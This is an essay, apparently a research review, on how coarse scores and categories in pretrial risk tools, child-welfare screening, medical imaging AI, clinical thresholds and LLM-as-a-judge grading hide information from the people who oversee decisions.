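It is hard to test whether overrides are correct because, once a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without it. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and others addressed this with a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In about half of first hearings, the court official who decided on bail saw the PSA, which consists of two scores from 1 to 6, for missing court and for new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime and a recommendation.

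Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the number who are released without cash bail and stay out of trouble is 600 without the tool and 620 with it. Randomization makes the groups alike, so about the same number in each would have behaved well if released. Officials with the tool must therefore have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on about 20 fewer people.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The officials' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and 75.5% when they did. Seeing it did not improve their error rate, and there was no clear evidence that it made the officials better at overriding the tool. Following the tool every time would have been worse than relying on the officials' own judgment, mainly because it would have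 imposed more unnecessary cash bail.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It found modest shifts towards the tool's recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when officials saw the score, compared with 58% when they did not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were accused of new crimes, against 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool also made no detectable difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

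Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool distinguished risk poorly in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest score to the highest. A finer scale based on the same inputs would probably not have helped much. The other is that bail rarely changed defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay.

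Results from a second site, in Utah, show how much the case for giving judges the PSA depends on one's values. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests there. The Utah judges, who decided from written files, were harsher than the tool, whereas the Dane County officials had been more lenient than it. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in about 20% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28% if they had. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the more the results favor giving judges the PSA. Under other values, the data do not show whether judges did better with or without it.

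Imai and colleagues also identify a limit that applies to exact scores as much as to tiers. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would prevent a crime, make one more likely or have no effect. Bail can affect two defendants with the same risk differently, so even a more precise score would leave the judge without a fact that matters to the decision.

MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time, so the tool may not have caused the improvement.

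### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by estimating the probability that the authorities will remove each child from home and the probability that someone will report the child again. It converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also displays "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

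For a time, some displayed scores were wrong, mainly because faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later for 11,802 reports that workers had discretion over, from January 2015 to December 2017. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

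Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that it marked by mistake. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Workers were about as likely to investigate a report that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. For scores that were too high, there was no such clear pattern except at the top of the scale.

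The later investigations suggest that many of these departures were right. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

This is the best field evidence that people can resist a faulty score, but it doesn't prove that they noticed the fault. Nobody assigned the errors at random. A family with a displayed score of 12 and a recalculated score of 18 probably had a history that would worry any worker who read it, so the worker might have investigated without looking at the score. The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. They are the same model's predictions with corrected inputs, and some reflect facts that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. Workers also often went along with the errors, investigating most of the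 reports that the screen wrongly marked as mandatory.

Several conditions probably helped the Allegheny caseworkers catch the tool's mistakes. They heard the call, which was not an input to the model, and they could look up the correct family history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and newer staff might rely on it more. The loan specialists, who had no such information, did better when they followed the AI more closely. The Allegheny caseworkers would have missed more of the families whose risk the score understated if they had followed it more closely.

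Every worker saw the same coarse format, so the study does not show that the format caused the good results. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether more detail would have helped. If the screen had listed the inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records.

### Can a simpler score be less fair?

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) that simplifying a score can reduce both accuracy and equity. They consider tools that rank people for a limited benefit, such as a college place, and treat some people with different true scores as equal. They assume that a larger share of a disadvantaged group has poor scores, but that group membership predicts nothing more once the full score is known.

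In an invented example, a court has 200 "medium" defendants and can release 50 of them. Of the 200, 100 belong to a disadvantaged group, the Greens, and the other 100 are Blues. Among the Greens, 20 have a 20% risk of rearrest and 80 have a 40% risk. Among the Blues, 60 have a 20% risk and 40 have a 40% risk. The table compares four ways to choose whom to release.

| Whom the court releases | Expected rearrests | Greens released, on average |
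|---|---|---|
| 50 at random from the whole tier | 16 | 25 |
| 50 Blues at random | 14 | 0 |
| The 20 Greens at 20% risk, then 30 others at random | 14 | 33 |
| 50 at random from everyone at 20% risk | 10 | 12.5 |

The tier gives the court a reason to discriminate. "Medium" Greens have an average risk of 36% and "medium" Blues 28%, so a court that knows the tier but not the exact score can reduce rearrests by releasing only Blues. Exact scores remove this reason, because a Green at 20% is as risky as a Blue at 20%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that simplification creates such an incentive in general. The tier is also miscalibrated within each group, since its average of 32% is too low for Greens and too high for Blues.

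They also prove that for any simplified score, some more complex one is both more accurate and more favorable to the disadvantaged group. The third row, for example, beats random choice from the tier on both counts, but it does so by treating the groups differently, which the law may forbid. The exact score in the last row is the most accurate but releases only half as many Greens as random choice. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that replacing tiers with exact scores would make a court fairer in this sense.

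Defenders of simple tools question how much accuracy these tools lose in practice. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that a formula using only age and the number of prior convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), argues that simple models often match complex ones on this type of data and that people can check them for errors. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) presents methods to improve the PSA's rules while keeping them transparent.

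These replies convincingly defend simple formulas, but they don't justify coarse output. Kentucky's checklist was simple enough for a defense lawyer to recalculate, yet the officer gave the judge only a level. Suppose a defendant has 14 points, 7 of them for another pending case. If the court has actually dismissed that case, the correct total is 7, which changes the level from "high" to "moderate" and brings a recommendation of release without money bail. The judge would have a reason to ask about the other case only if the officer reported the points and the reasons for them, not just the level.

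### Checking one case and auditing the tool

Allegheny's workers limited the harm from faulty scores, but their overrides apparently did not reveal the fault. A single override looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Researchers saw the pattern only when they compared displayed scores with recalculated ones for thousands of reports. They could not recreate the fault afterwards, so they needed a record of the scores displayed at the time.

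Kentucky's court records had a similar gap, since they contained each defendant's risk level but not the points. Albright could study the cutoffs between levels only because the answers used to calculate the points had survived. An agency that wants to audit its tool should therefore store the inputs, the exact score and the category the official saw.

Catching a tool's mistakes also requires data on outcomes. No official in Dane County could have learned from a single hearing that defendants with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions should evaluate such tools by their effects on decisions and people's lives, because an accurate prediction may improve neither. When officials' decisions prevent some outcomes from being observed, one of the few reliable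 ways to measure those effects is to withhold the tool from a random share of cases, as Dane County did.

Even a good audit would not replace a judge's check for errors about individual defendants. If an audit showed that Kentucky's officers wrongly recorded a pending case for one defendant in 20, the state could fix its procedures, but a judge on the telephone would still not know whether this defendant's record was wrong.

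## What do clinical scales leave out of a model's reading of a patient?

A COMPAS tier is a coarse version of the tool's own score, but doctors defined disease grades long before anyone trained a model to read scans. A model may therefore detect something in an X-ray that isn't part of any grade, however many steps the scale has. Knee arthritis is the best-studied example.

### A knee grade and the pain it misses

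Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) explains that the grade depends on three signs in an X-ray: a narrower gap between the bones, bony spurs called osteophytes, and hardened bone beneath the cartilage. A difference of one grade can move a patient from conservative treatment to steroid injections, or change whether they qualify for referral to a surgeon. Some insurers also require the grade before they approve a knee replacement.

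The scale dates from the 1950s and was based on white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. This may be because factors outside the knee, such as stress, make their pain worse, or because their knees have damage that the grade does not record.

In 2021, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested these explanations with X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee, on a questionnaire scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (none), whereas most earlier models had learned to reproduce radiologists' grades. The training set included 2,877 patients, and the test set included 1,295 others.

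During training, the network tried to minimize

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σ (feature − predicted feature)²

where the sum covers 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the grade, and λ sets how much they count. The features guided the network towards medically meaningful patterns, but its only input was the X-ray.

The researchers then measured how much of the gap in pain between groups remained among people with equally severe arthritis. They used a regression to predict pain from group membership and severity, measuring severity first by the radiologist's grade and then by the network's score. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The gap fell to 9.7 points after adjusting for the grade and to 6.1 points after adjusting for the network's score.

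| Gap in pain | Size in points | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network's score accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The margins of error are wide (3–16% and 33–56% for the racial gap), but they don't overlap.

### Why more grades would not fix the scale

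The network's score is continuous and the grade has only five steps, but that difference accounts for only about a sixth of the score's advantage in explaining pain. Pierson's team tested this by cutting the score into five bins that held the same numbers of knees as the five grades. The exact score explained 16% of the variation in pain, the binned score 15% and the grade 10%. The binned score also narrowed the racial gap almost as much as the exact one.

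The binned score and the grade agreed on only 49% of knees. They would have agreed on all of them if the grade were a coarsened version of the network's score, because coarsening preserves order and each bin held as many knees as the matching grade. The network therefore ranked the knees differently from the grade. Splitting grade 1 into finer steps based on bone spurs would not separate a painful knee from a painless one if they differ in something other than the three signs. This mild form of ontology mismatch leaves residual information, meaning that the X-ray still helps to predict pain once the grade is known.

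Whether this is a fault in the scale depends on how it is used. The grade describes visible damage, and damaged knees do not always hurt. It becomes misleading when researchers treat it as a full measure of the physical causes of pain and attribute any remaining pain to factors outside the knee, or when surgeons use it to decide whose pain to treat. In a simulation, Pierson's team counted a knee as potentially eligible for replacement if the patient had severe pain and a grade of 3 or 4, which included 11% of Black patients' knees. When they replaced the grade with the binned score, keeping the total number of severe knees the same, the figure rose to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they did not observe surgeons' decisions and no trial has shown that the benefit of surgery varies with the knee's appearance on an X-ray.

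The choice of training target matters as much as the output format. When the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the grade, it explained 87% of the variation in grades. Its exact output would give an overseer a finer version of the grade, with the same omissions. Much of the field still trains models to predict the grade. *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction*, a review, describes a 2025 model of this kind that agreed well with human readers (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). *Knee-xRAI* measures the three signs separately, so a doctor can check why a knee received grade 3. That makes errors in applying the scale easier to find, but it can't reveal a sign that the scale leaves out.

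### Is the pain really in the knee?

The network's score left 84% of the variation in pain and more than half of the racial gap unexplained. This supports a weaker claim than the one Jure Leskovec, a member of Pierson's team, made in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee". Nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network used, so a radiologist can't yet look for them.

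The network might also have relied on clues unrelated to the joint. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which researchers used knee X-rays from the same collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to the Medical Independent (2025), the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee X-ray doesn't show what a patient eats or drinks, so the models must have used other information that correlated with diet, such as differences between X-ray machines.

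Pierson's team had anticipated this objection. Their score still predicted pain, though somewhat less strongly, after they adjusted for recruitment site, age, sex, body mass index, smoking, drinking and other factors. They also trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. A network that had only learned the quirks of particular machines should fail this test. On average, the score accounted for 31% of the racial gap at the unseen site, compared with 7% for the grade.

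The network's score may partly reflect a patient's race. If so, adjusting for the score would shrink the racial gap in pain even if it contained no extra information about the joint. The score predicted pain among people of the same race, income group and education level, so it can't reflect group membership alone. But that doesn't show how much of the 43% reflects the condition of the knee.

In another experiment, the team removed all Black patients from the training data, so the network could not learn directly that Black patients report more pain. Its score still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large but diverse training sets. The researchers conclude that diverse data helped the network learn signs of damage that matter for underserved patients. The drop could also mean that part of the original result came from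 recognizing race. The lower figure is probably the safer one to rely on, since it holds under either explanation.

It is also unclear whether the network found anything new. In Health Imaging's *AI sees pain points in x-rays radiologists can’t, particularly in Black patients*, the radiologist Judy Gichoya suggests it may be "something we do see, but in the wrong way". Pierson's team tested this by adjusting for all 19 features that radiologists had scored, and the network's score still predicted pain just as strongly. However, radiologists had scored most of these features only in people who reached at least grade 2 in one knee during the study, and the team assumed that everyone else had none of them. The test is therefore weakest for people with low grades, for whom a painful but "healthy" knee matters most.

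Pierson's team asked for tests in other populations, but two later studies used the same collection. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict pain and other symptoms from more than 50,000 of its X-rays. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, used it to infer damage to cartilage and the meniscus that doctors normally need an MRI scan to see. This suggests that the pain network could have detected soft-tissue damage, which is not among the grade's three signs.

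### Tumor grades that lose little when cut into groups

The result is different for prostate cancer. Pathologists examine the tumor under a microscope and judge how far its glands have lost their normal structure. They identify "Gleason patterns" in the tissue and combine them into a Grade Group from 1 to 5. In *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021) trained a system to identify the same patterns and convert them into a continuous risk score, which they then divided into groups analogous to the pathologists'.

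They compared the versions by their C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score dies of the cancer first. Among 1,517 patients whose original pathology report included a grade, the C-index was 0.87 for the continuous score, 0.85 for the same score sorted into groups and 0.79 for the pathologists' grades. Grouping the score lowered the C-index by 0.02. The gap between the AI's groups and the pathologists' grades was about three times as large, though the margin of error for that gap extended to zero.

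In both the knee and the prostate study, replacing the human grade with AI groups gained more than replacing those groups with an exact score. The reasons probably differ. The knee network learned from patients' pain instead of the grade's definition. The prostate system started from the pathologists' own concepts, so its advantage may come from applying them more consistently and measuring the share of each pattern more exactly. A hospital could therefore keep the familiar five groups for the prostate and still get most of the benefit, but for the knee it would have to change what the categories mean.

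### Radiologists who give a number and a category

In some studies, doctors record their own judgment in both formats. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) tested an AI assistant that circled suspicious areas on chest scans and described the level of suspicion in words. Six radiologists in the United States and six in Japan each read the same scans with and without the assistant, at least a month apart. For every scan, they rated their suspicion of cancer from 0 to 100, assigned a category from their country's screening system (Lung-RADS or Sendai) and made a recommendation.

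| | US, without AI | US, with AI | Japan, without AI | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the 0–100 suspicion score | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Cancers placed in an actionable category | 67.3% | 67.5% | 98% | 100% |
| Cancer-free cases kept out of those categories | 57% | 63% | 23% | 30% |

In Japan, radiologists' suspicion scores ranked a patient with cancer above one without it 93% of the time, even without AI. Yet the radiologists placed 77% of cancer-free patients in a category that called for action. They could evidently tell most of these patients apart from the ones with cancer, so the false alarms are due in large part to the position of the Sendai system's lowest cut point. That cut point may be sensible if missing a cancer is much worse than an extra scan. Only 17 of the Japanese patients had cancer, so the figures for detecting it are imprecise.

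The assistant's benefit was also easier to see in the categories than in the suspicion scores. It clearly reduced false alarms in both countries, but its effect on the Japanese suspicion scores could have been due to chance. A small change in suspicion can move many patients across a cut point when their scores lie close to it. Kiraly and colleagues chose difficult cases, so this probably happened more often than it would in ordinary screening.

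A mammography study shows why a number on a clinical scale should not be read as a probability. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022), 12 French radiologists gave each breast a category from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and a suspicion score from 1 to 100. Each category covered an equal range of scores, so 41 to 60 corresponded to category 3, for which doctors recommend close monitoring. In ordinary practice, only about 3% of category 3 findings are cancer. A radiologist who gives a score of 50 is therefore describing a risk close to 3%.

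Category 3, which covers the uncertain cases in the middle of the scale, was also the category where readers agreed least with the expert who had set the reference. Without the AI score, they chose it for only 26% of the breasts that the expert had placed there. This rose to 29% when they could see an AI score from 1 to 10. Agreement over all five categories improved more, from a weighted kappa of 0.549 to 0.626.

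### A percentage, a grade and a label on one screen

A hospital can show an AI's estimate in more than one format. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists three at once in *Quantitative Glandular Tissue Component Assessment on Breast Ultrasound*. Their AI estimates what percentage of the breast's fibrous and glandular tissue is glandular. This percentage is associated with the risk of later cancer in women with dense breasts, but the AI does not detect cancer itself. The screen displayed the percentage, one of four categories with cut points at 25%, 50% and 75%, and a "low" or "high" label split at 50%.

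Across 150 women, the AI's percentages were off by an average of 3.9 points, its four-level category was right for 78% of the women, and its label was right for 96%. Accuracy appears higher on the coarser scales only because the label hides errors that do not cross 50%.

The AI graded 26 of the 36 women in the top category too low, placing 25 of them one category down and one two categories down. Its percentages for women in the top category were too low by an average of 10 points. The label was still correct for 25 of the 26 women, because both upper categories count as "high". An auditor who saw only labels would therefore have seen only one of these 26 errors. The categories reveal that the AI grades these women too low, but a developer also needs the percentages to know how large the error is and correct it.

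The percentage also helps with individual patients, because a radiologist who sees "category 3, 72%" knows that a small error would change the category.

All four radiologists agreed with the reference more often when they used the AI, by an average of 18 percentage points for the two junior readers and 12 for the two senior ones. But they always read the images without AI first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They also saw all three formats together, so the study can't show which of them helped.

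### Categories that decide who gets a second reader

Some categories direct doctors' attention and leave the diagnosis to them. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. MASAI, Kristina Lång's randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

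Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, yet found 338 cancers there, compared with 262 in the control group. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, add the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not worse. Screening found 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

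This trial is the strongest evidence in this area that a coarse category can improve care, and its design helps explain why. The cut between 9 and 10 only determines whether a second radiologist looks. A mistake there does less harm than a wrong diagnosis because a radiologist still reads every image. But radiologists also saw the AI's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the benefit of sorting the examinations from the benefit of helping people read them.

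If a screening program let AI clear some mammograms alone, the cut point would matter much more. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* plots the share of cleared mammograms that contain a cancer against the share of the caseload that radiologists no longer read. A program could use this curve to decide how many missed cancers it would accept for a given reduction in radiologists' workload.

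### What does a score of 6 mean?

Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is a score enough?* that radiologists learn very little from a score without context, so the knee and ultrasound studies may not mean that doctors should always see the exact score. One mammography program scores images from 1 to 10 and another uses percentages, so a radiologist may have to interpret several unrelated scales in a day. A software update can change the same image's score from 3 to 2. Radiologists may disagree about which score justifies a biopsy, and their views may change with experience. Few know how scores are distributed among their own patients. Colors can also be misread, since about 8% of men of European descent have red-green color blindness.

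Most of these objections apply to categories too. An update can also change who counts as "high risk", and radiologists can disagree about what to do with "medium". The objections are really to scores that nobody has explained, and the remedy that Bernstein and colleagues propose is more numbers. For each score, a hospital would use its own past cases to calculate two error rates:

- The false discovery rate is the share of patients with that score or a higher one who do not have the disease.
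- The false omission rate is the share of patients with a lower score who do have it.

In one example, a breast cancer score threshold of 0.2 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%. A radiologist then knows that 2% of women who score at least 0.2 have cancer, far fewer than the score might suggest.

The proposal's weakness is that each rate combines very different patients. Suppose 1,000 women in the hospital's records scored at least 0.2, and 20 of them had cancer. Five of the 900 who scored below 0.5 had cancer, as did 15 of the other 100. A woman who scores 0.21 belongs with the 900, whose risk was about 0.6%. The false discovery rate for all 1,000 is 98%, which implies a risk of 2%, more than three times as high. The two rates are useful for choosing a cut point, but for a particular patient the hospital should report a calibrated risk.

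Bernstein and colleagues predict that showing these rates would make radiologists more consistent and reduce false positives. They describe an experiment in which the same radiologists would read the same images with and without the rates, but they had not yet run it.

### Round numbers that change who gets treated

*Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* argues that published clinical cut points often mark little more than the middle of the group that researchers studied. A patient above such a cut point may only be above average compared with the participants in an old study.

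Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for signs that such cut points harm patients. They reasoned that risk should change smoothly as a measurement gets worse, so a sudden jump or drop at a round number suggests that doctors change treatment there.

Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily from 12% at a blood level of 2.5 to 18% at 3.5, and treatment keeps it at 12%. Doctors should treat everyone above 2.5. If they wait until 3.5, patients just below that level die at a rate of almost 18% and patients just above it at 12%. The sicker patients appear safer, and everyone between 2.5 and 3.5 faces a risk that treatment could reduce.

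The researchers searched for this pattern in the records of pneumonia patients from 78 US hospitals in the 1980s, and of intensive care patients at one hospital over roughly three decades. Their model adds up a separate risk curve for each measurement, so they could inspect each curve for jumps and reversals. They found several:

- Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In the most recent intensive care data, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels, from 3 to 5 mg/dL, and fell sharply above them. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6.
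- High blood sodium became more dangerous up to 150 mEq/L and then less so. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Doctors gave more fluids to the patients with the highest levels.
- Risk used to jump at ages 50, 55 and 60. Those jumps have become smoother over time, but one at 80 remains.

These patterns do not prove that earlier treatment would save lives. Patients on either side of a cut point may differ in ways the records don't show, and some jumps may be due to small numbers of patients. Lengerich and colleagues call for prospective studies. They want hospitals to keep simple scores but check whether the cut points are in the right place.

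Their results also show a limit of exact scores. A model trained on these records learns how patients fare under existing treatment rules. It may give a patient with a sodium level of 156 a low risk score because doctors have always treated such patients aggressively. In the pneumonia data, patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death, probably because they were also treated aggressively. If a hospital used the score to decide who needs urgent care, it could withhold the treatment that made the score low. A more precise score would have the same problem, because treatment based on the old cut point affected the outcomes in the training data. Before relying on the score, an overseer needs to know whether it estimates the patient's risk with or without the usual treatment.

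## What is lost when language models grade on rubrics and sort by policy?

Like the models that grade knees, language models now apply scales that people designed. Developers ask one model to grade another's answers from 1 to 5, or to sort messages into content policy categories, and overseers usually see only the grade or category. A grade is a coarse version of a distribution that the model has already computed, so much of the lost detail can be recovered with little extra computation. Detail lost in sorting by policy is harder to recover because the categories have no order and often overlap.

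### Two answers that both score 4

Suppose a company uses a language model as a judge of its customer-service chatbot, with 1 for a useless or harmful answer and 5 for an excellent one. The judge reads the rubric, the question and the answer, and computes a probability for every token that could come next, including the digits 1 to 5. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities of those five digits form its output distribution. The company's software normally keeps the most likely digit and discards the rest. Here are three invented answers:

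| Answer | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 4 | 3.2 |
| C | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 3 | 3.2 |

A language model judge may give answers A and B the same score of 4, even if it came close to giving B a 2. The mean of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, separates A from B. But B then looks the same as answer C, which had no chance of a 2. A company that wants a person to check every answer that might deserve a 2 therefore needs the full distribution of probabilities.

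The 40% is the judge's probability of writing "2", which may differ from the probability that a human grader would write it. The company would have to compare the two on past answers before relying on the figure.

### Why the mean beats the most likely score

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how useful the discarded probabilities are. They had GPT-4o and three smaller models judge pairs of answers for which people had already picked the better one. In the simplest format, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the higher-scoring answer counted as its choice. A tie earned the judge half a point.

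The mean score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, formats and types of question. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers, GPT-4o scored each answer separately without writing out any reasoning. Its accuracy was 88.0% with the mean and 84.0% with the most likely score.

Ties account for nearly all of that gap. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and counting each tie as half correct gives 50% accuracy on those pairs. The mean was higher for the better answer on 72% of them. An improvement of 22 percentage points on 17% of the pairs adds about 3.7 percentage points to overall accuracy.

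Extending the scale to 99 points did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found something similar with GPT-5. Asked for scores from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt tied. A scale can therefore look fine-grained to the overseer even when the model makes only coarse distinctions with it.

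The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But when Landesberg used them to pick the best of four answers, the picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts got good answers from every model and others got bad ones.

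GPT-5 could often distinguish answers that it had scored equally. Landesberg asked it to compare 7,000 pairs directly, which reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the improvement from 21% to 61% of what was possible. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. The gains were also less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

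Landesberg also compared ways of measuring the judge's confidence in these choices. Token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.27, while probabilities that the judge stated when asked had an error of 0.12. The small models discussed earlier showed the opposite pattern, with stated confidence worse than internal probabilities. An overseer can't assume either source is better without testing them.

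To make decisions more cautious, Wang, Zhang and Choi tried lowering each mean by a measure of how far the distribution extends below it. In the example above, this would reduce B from 3.2 to about 2.4 and C only to about 3.0. The adjustment raised accuracy on RewardBench by just 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, but those tests counted all mistakes equally. The adjustment could matter more to a company that would rather get several mediocre answers than one terrible one.

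### How written reasoning hides doubt

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, this narrowed the judge's score distribution. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

For example, suppose answer B omits a safety warning, and the judge's explanation has a 60% chance of calling the omission minor and a 40% chance of calling it serious. Before the judge writes anything, its probabilities reflect both possibilities. Once it has written "the omission is minor", the probability that it will give a 2 instead of a 4 falls close to zero. The final distribution therefore doesn't show the uncertainty about which explanation the judge would write. If the company ran the judge ten times with random sampling, about four runs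 would give a 2.

Explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% when the researchers kept only the most likely score, but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% when they used the mean. With the mean, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell further, from 79.3% to 72.7%. Reasoning did help smaller models when they chose the better of two answers without scoring them. The researchers tried only one prompt style per format, and their models wrote brief explanations, so the effect may differ for current models that reason at length. Still, a judge that assigns 99% probability to a score of 4 after writing an explanation may be no more reliable than one that assigns 60% without an explanation.

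### Scores that contradict comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem, in which a judge may give two answers the same score but prefer one when it compares them directly, or even prefer the one with the lower score. With a five-point scale, Llama 3.1 70B's scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. To reduce these conflicts, the researchers asked for a score out of 100, took the mean of the distribution over scores and converted it back to the original scale. Conflicts fell to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

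Part of this improvement is automatic, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and two means are rarely equal. The method made the judge much more consistent but only slightly more accurate, if at all. GPT-4o's new scores were closer than its old ones to human-checked scores in 50.3% of tests on the five-point scale and 55.6% on the 100-point scale.

### How many points should a scale have?

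Two studies from 2026 seem to give different answers. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on three scales. The researchers measured agreement between the average human and model ratings using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two match exactly. Agreement was highest on a scale of 0 to 5 (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805).

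This is weak evidence for coarse categories, because raters could use fractions on every scale, and 3.7 out of 5 is as fine a distinction as 74 out of 100. The study shows that the range of numbers affects how people and models use a scale. The best range also varied by task, with agreement highest on 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing and on 0 to 10 for open-ended conversation.

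*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested scales with 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100 points on 30 combinations of dataset and judge. Each scale was best in at least one combination. When the same scale was used for every combination, rankings from a 1 to 10 scale were closer to human rankings than those from a 1 to 5 scale, with an average rank correlation of 0.181 compared with 0.149. Li and colleagues had found 0 to 10 the worst range, but they measured whether scores matched human scores in value, while *JudgeMoE* measured whether the scores put answers in the same order as people did.

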